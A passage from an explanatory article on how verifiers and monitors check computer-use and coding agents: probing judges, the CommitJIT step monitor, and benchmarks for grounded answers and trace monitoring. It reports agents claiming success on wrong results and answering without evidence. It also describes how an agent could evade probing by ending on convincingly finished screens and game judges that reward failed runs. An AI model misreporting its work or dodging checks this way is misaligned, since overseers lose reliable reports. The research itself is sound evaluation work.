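Wang's team also examined 33 desktop cases in which the recorded run lacked the deciding evidence but the live system still had it. The trained judge directed 61.9 percent of the probe's actions at relevant evidence, compared with 47.6 percent for GPT-5.4. Aimless scrolling and waiting fell from 16.2 to 5.5 percent. In one case, the agent had to turn off Presenter Console, a feature of a presentation program. The trained judge's check named the menu that contains the setting, and the probe confirmed the setting in two steps. With a check that named only the feature, the probe took nine steps and didn't find the setting. These figures measure how the verifiers searched, not how accurate they were on the 33 cases.

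### What happened when VeriCUA trained an agent

The team then used the verdicts to train a 4B agent. Before training, the agent solved 123 of 280 tasks at least once in four tries. After training, it solved 127 with a passive verifier's rewards, 128 with the untrained judge's and 132 with the trained judge's. On the 74 tasks that used several applications, none of which appeared in training, the count rose from 13 to 17 with the trained judge and to 15 with each of the other two. The order is as expected, but the differences are only a few tasks. Cui's team found a larger effect with a 7B agent and 6,000 training tasks. The agent's success rate rose from 22.4 to 34.3 percent with VAGEN's rewards and to 30.5 percent with those of the next-best verifier, which also probes.

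While VeriCUA was training the agent, its trained judge used the probe in only 4.3 percent of its verdicts, so about 96 percent of the rewards were based on the agent's own record. The judge's verdicts disagreed with the scripts 18.6 percent of the time. Wrongly rejected successes and unresolved verdicts account for at most 5 percentage points of this, which suggests that 13 percent or more of all verdicts rewarded a failed run. Li's team considers rewarding failed runs the most harmful kind of error.

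The judge probes only when its confidence is low, so an agent could learn to avoid probes by ending its runs on screens that look convincingly finished. Wang's team did not test for this. Probing a random share of runs, whatever the judge's confidence, would catch some of these cases. Reserving camera time for a robot's monitor helps in a similar way.

### Checking only the steps that are hard to undo

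VeriCUA gives its verdict after the agent has finished, which is too late to stop a payment. A monitor can instead check actions before they take effect, but checking all of them creates a different problem. Abrich (2026), in *Screenshots Are Not State*, considers a critic that wrongly blocks a harmless step with probability ε. If its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false block in a run of T steps is

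1 − (1 − ε)ᵀ

With ε = 0.05 and 25 steps, that is 72.3 percent. Most of those steps only navigate. A typical office task has one to three steps that change anything, such as submitting a form or sending a message. If the monitor checks only K such steps, with a false-block rate of α at each, the chance is

1 − (1 − α)ᴷ ≤ Kα

With α = 0.05 and two such steps, the chance of at least one false alarm is 9.75 percent. The monitor can still check every harmful change, because every change passes through one of these steps. This assumes that the software can recognise all such steps, including a click on a harmless-looking button that saves immediately.

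Abrich's company develops CommitJIT, a program of this kind that wraps around an existing agent, and offers commercial services built on it. Before a step that changes something, the program checks the action against written rules and the facts supplied for the task. Afterwards it reads the result back, and can do so by inspecting the next screen, reopening the saved record, reading the record through a separate session, or querying the database if one is available.

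Reading the result back is necessary because reducing false blocks doesn't supply missing evidence. On 120 recorded desktop runs, a critic that ran at every step blocked all 63 successful runs. Checking only at steps that change something blocked 11 of them but caught only 15 of the 57 failures. A later version, which compared the first and last screenshots, caught 52 percent of failures and blocked 7 percent of successes on 160 runs in applications it had not trained on. About 45 percent of the failures involved files, mail folders or settings that the screenshots didn't show.

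When CommitJIT cannot confirm a result, it abstains and hands the task to a person. Abrich tested this on 52 runs of hospital administration tasks. Without CommitJIT, the agents completed 20 correctly and reported success on 32 that were wrong. With it, only one wrong result passed as a success, but CommitJIT confirmed just six correct ones and referred the other 45 runs to a person. Of these, 28 had a real problem and 17 were fine. For medical records, 17 unnecessary reviews may be acceptable if they come with 31 fewer hidden errors. In another test, on clinical tasks, CommitJIT abstained in all 12 runs, so it had no hidden errors but also confirmed no completed work. A verifier's error rate is therefore hard to interpret without the number of tasks it allowed to finish.

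The paper also corrects a result from its first version, which reported that agents restarted after a crash entered a record twice in 21 of 32 episodes without the wrapper and never with it. The unwrapped agents had received only the page's buttons, form fields and links, not its text, so they often couldn't see the record they had already saved. Abrich repeated the test with page text and a notes field for every agent, and none of them duplicated a record in 32 episodes. The wrapper's remaining advantage was fewer calls to the model, 100 compared with 280.

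### Answers that the agent never verified

When a task ends in an answer instead of a saved change, the agent's record can settle whether the agent had any basis for what it told the user.

Nam, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *EVIDENT*, tested this with 220 tasks on live English and Korean websites. For each task, people wrote down what an agent would have to observe to justify an answer, without prescribing the answer or the route. The benchmark then applies three successively stricter standards. Task success requires an answer that appears to complete the task. Evidence success also requires that the agent observed the necessary evidence, and grounded success requires that this evidence supports the answer's main claims. On the 70 English tasks, the leading commercial agents scored:

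| Agent | Task success | Evidence success | Grounded success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 87.1% | 70.0% | 55.7% |
| Claude | 80.0% | 57.1% | 35.7% |
| GPT | 70.0% | 61.4% | 51.4% |

Claude scored 10 points higher than GPT on apparent task success but almost 16 points lower on grounded success. An operator who chose on apparent task success would have picked the agent that verified its statements less often.

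In one run, a user asked what the health website WebMD says about burnout. The agent answered that WebMD recognises it as a real medical condition. Its screenshots showed only a page of search results on related subjects, such as diabetes burnout and parental burnout. The answer is plausible and might be true, but the agent had not read it on WebMD.

The benchmark's judge is a passive verifier because it reads only the recorded screenshots. This suits its purpose, since the screenshots show what the agent observed, and a fresh visit to the website could turn up evidence the agent never had. Three people reviewed 27 Gemini runs that the judge had flagged for missing evidence, and all three agreed with it on 25. But like citation recall, grounded success does not measure whether the agent's choice of sources was one-sided.

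### Evidence that is recorded but hard to find

A monitor can also fail when the record contains everything it needs. Coding agents leave long trails of messages, commands and edited files, and the few lines that matter may be far apart. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, built a benchmark called AgentMonBench to measure how well monitors find them. It has three parts with 100 cases each:

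- **SpecGAP:** the researchers deleted several requirements from a project's description, and the monitor has to find the behaviour in the code that the description no longer mentions.
- **SilentSwap:** they changed five behaviours in a program without causing any existing test to fail. One such change would be to score answers by similarity when the description calls for an exact match.
- **FeedbackTrace:** the monitor reads a real session up to the point where the user objected to something the agent had done. It has to identify the decision that the user should have been asked to confirm, and cite the evidence.

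In FeedbackTrace, eight recent models cited at least one correct piece of evidence in 34 to 55 percent of sessions. Averaged over three of the models, the rate fell from 66.7 percent for the shortest third of the records to 42.2 percent for the longest third.

Sun and colleagues then organised the evidence before the monitor read it. Their method groups each request with the actions and replies that followed, links related groups and keeps a reference to the original text. It uses no language model and adds no new facts. The rate still rose for all eight models, to between 37 and 61 percent. Reorganising a record cannot increase what an ideal monitor could detect from it, so the gain must come from evidence that the models had received but failed to use.

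The same problem affects verifiers of computer-use agents. When Nam's team gave their judge the screenshots directly, it agreed with people in 58 to 72 percent of cases. When an earlier step extracted the relevant text and visual details, agreement rose to between 89 and 97 percent. In OS-Themis, one model picks out the key steps of a run before others judge them. Without that selection, the share of accepted runs that had succeeded fell from 92.8 to 79.7 percent. Li and colleagues attribute the drop to many small, correct steps that hid the one decisive failure.

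Good organisation can also reveal that evidence is missing. Sun's team connected their method to OpenAI's coding agent Codex and had it review a project. The project's tests of an outside service all passed, but the records contained only a stored response from an earlier request. Codex reported that nobody had confirmed the live connection, which could be checked with a fresh request.

### What probing costs and what it cannot recover

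Fresh checks take time. VAGEN used an average of 17.4 steps to verify a desktop task that took the agent 28.5 steps, so checking every run increases the total number of steps by more than half. It needed fewer screenshots than one of the best passive methods because it chose which ones to read, but it needed a running copy of the system for every verdict. This is a serious burden in training, which may involve tens of thousands of runs.

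A probe can also change what it inspects. If it opens march.csv in a spreadsheet program and accidentally saves it, the program may rewrite the dates in another format. VeriCUA's second round of probing starts from whatever state the first round left. Wang's team records the true outcome before any probing begins and instructs the probe not to alter anything, but the probe still has tools for clicking and typing. Cui's team found that VAGEN rarely altered important evidence even without a restriction, but they still recommend running such verifiers in an isolated environment with limited permissions. For example, the software could give the probe a copy of march.csv.

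Some facts don't appear on any screen a probe could open. Abrich lists changes that take effect only after the check, changes made by another worker on the same job, and records that no list or search displays. CommitJIT addresses these by writing each intended change to a permanent log before the agent makes it, but Abrich has not yet tested whether this helps agents that can read the page text.

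Erased evidence is even harder to check. Suppose the folder already held a march.csv with a colleague's manual corrections, and the agent replaced it. The new file contains exactly the right rows, so a probe of the final state would find nothing wrong. A verifier with a full log might see that the agent confirmed a prompt to replace an existing file and infer that something was lost, but it would need a copy from before the run to find out what the old file contained. Neither VeriCUA's tests nor VAGEN's measured how often verifiers miss such losses.
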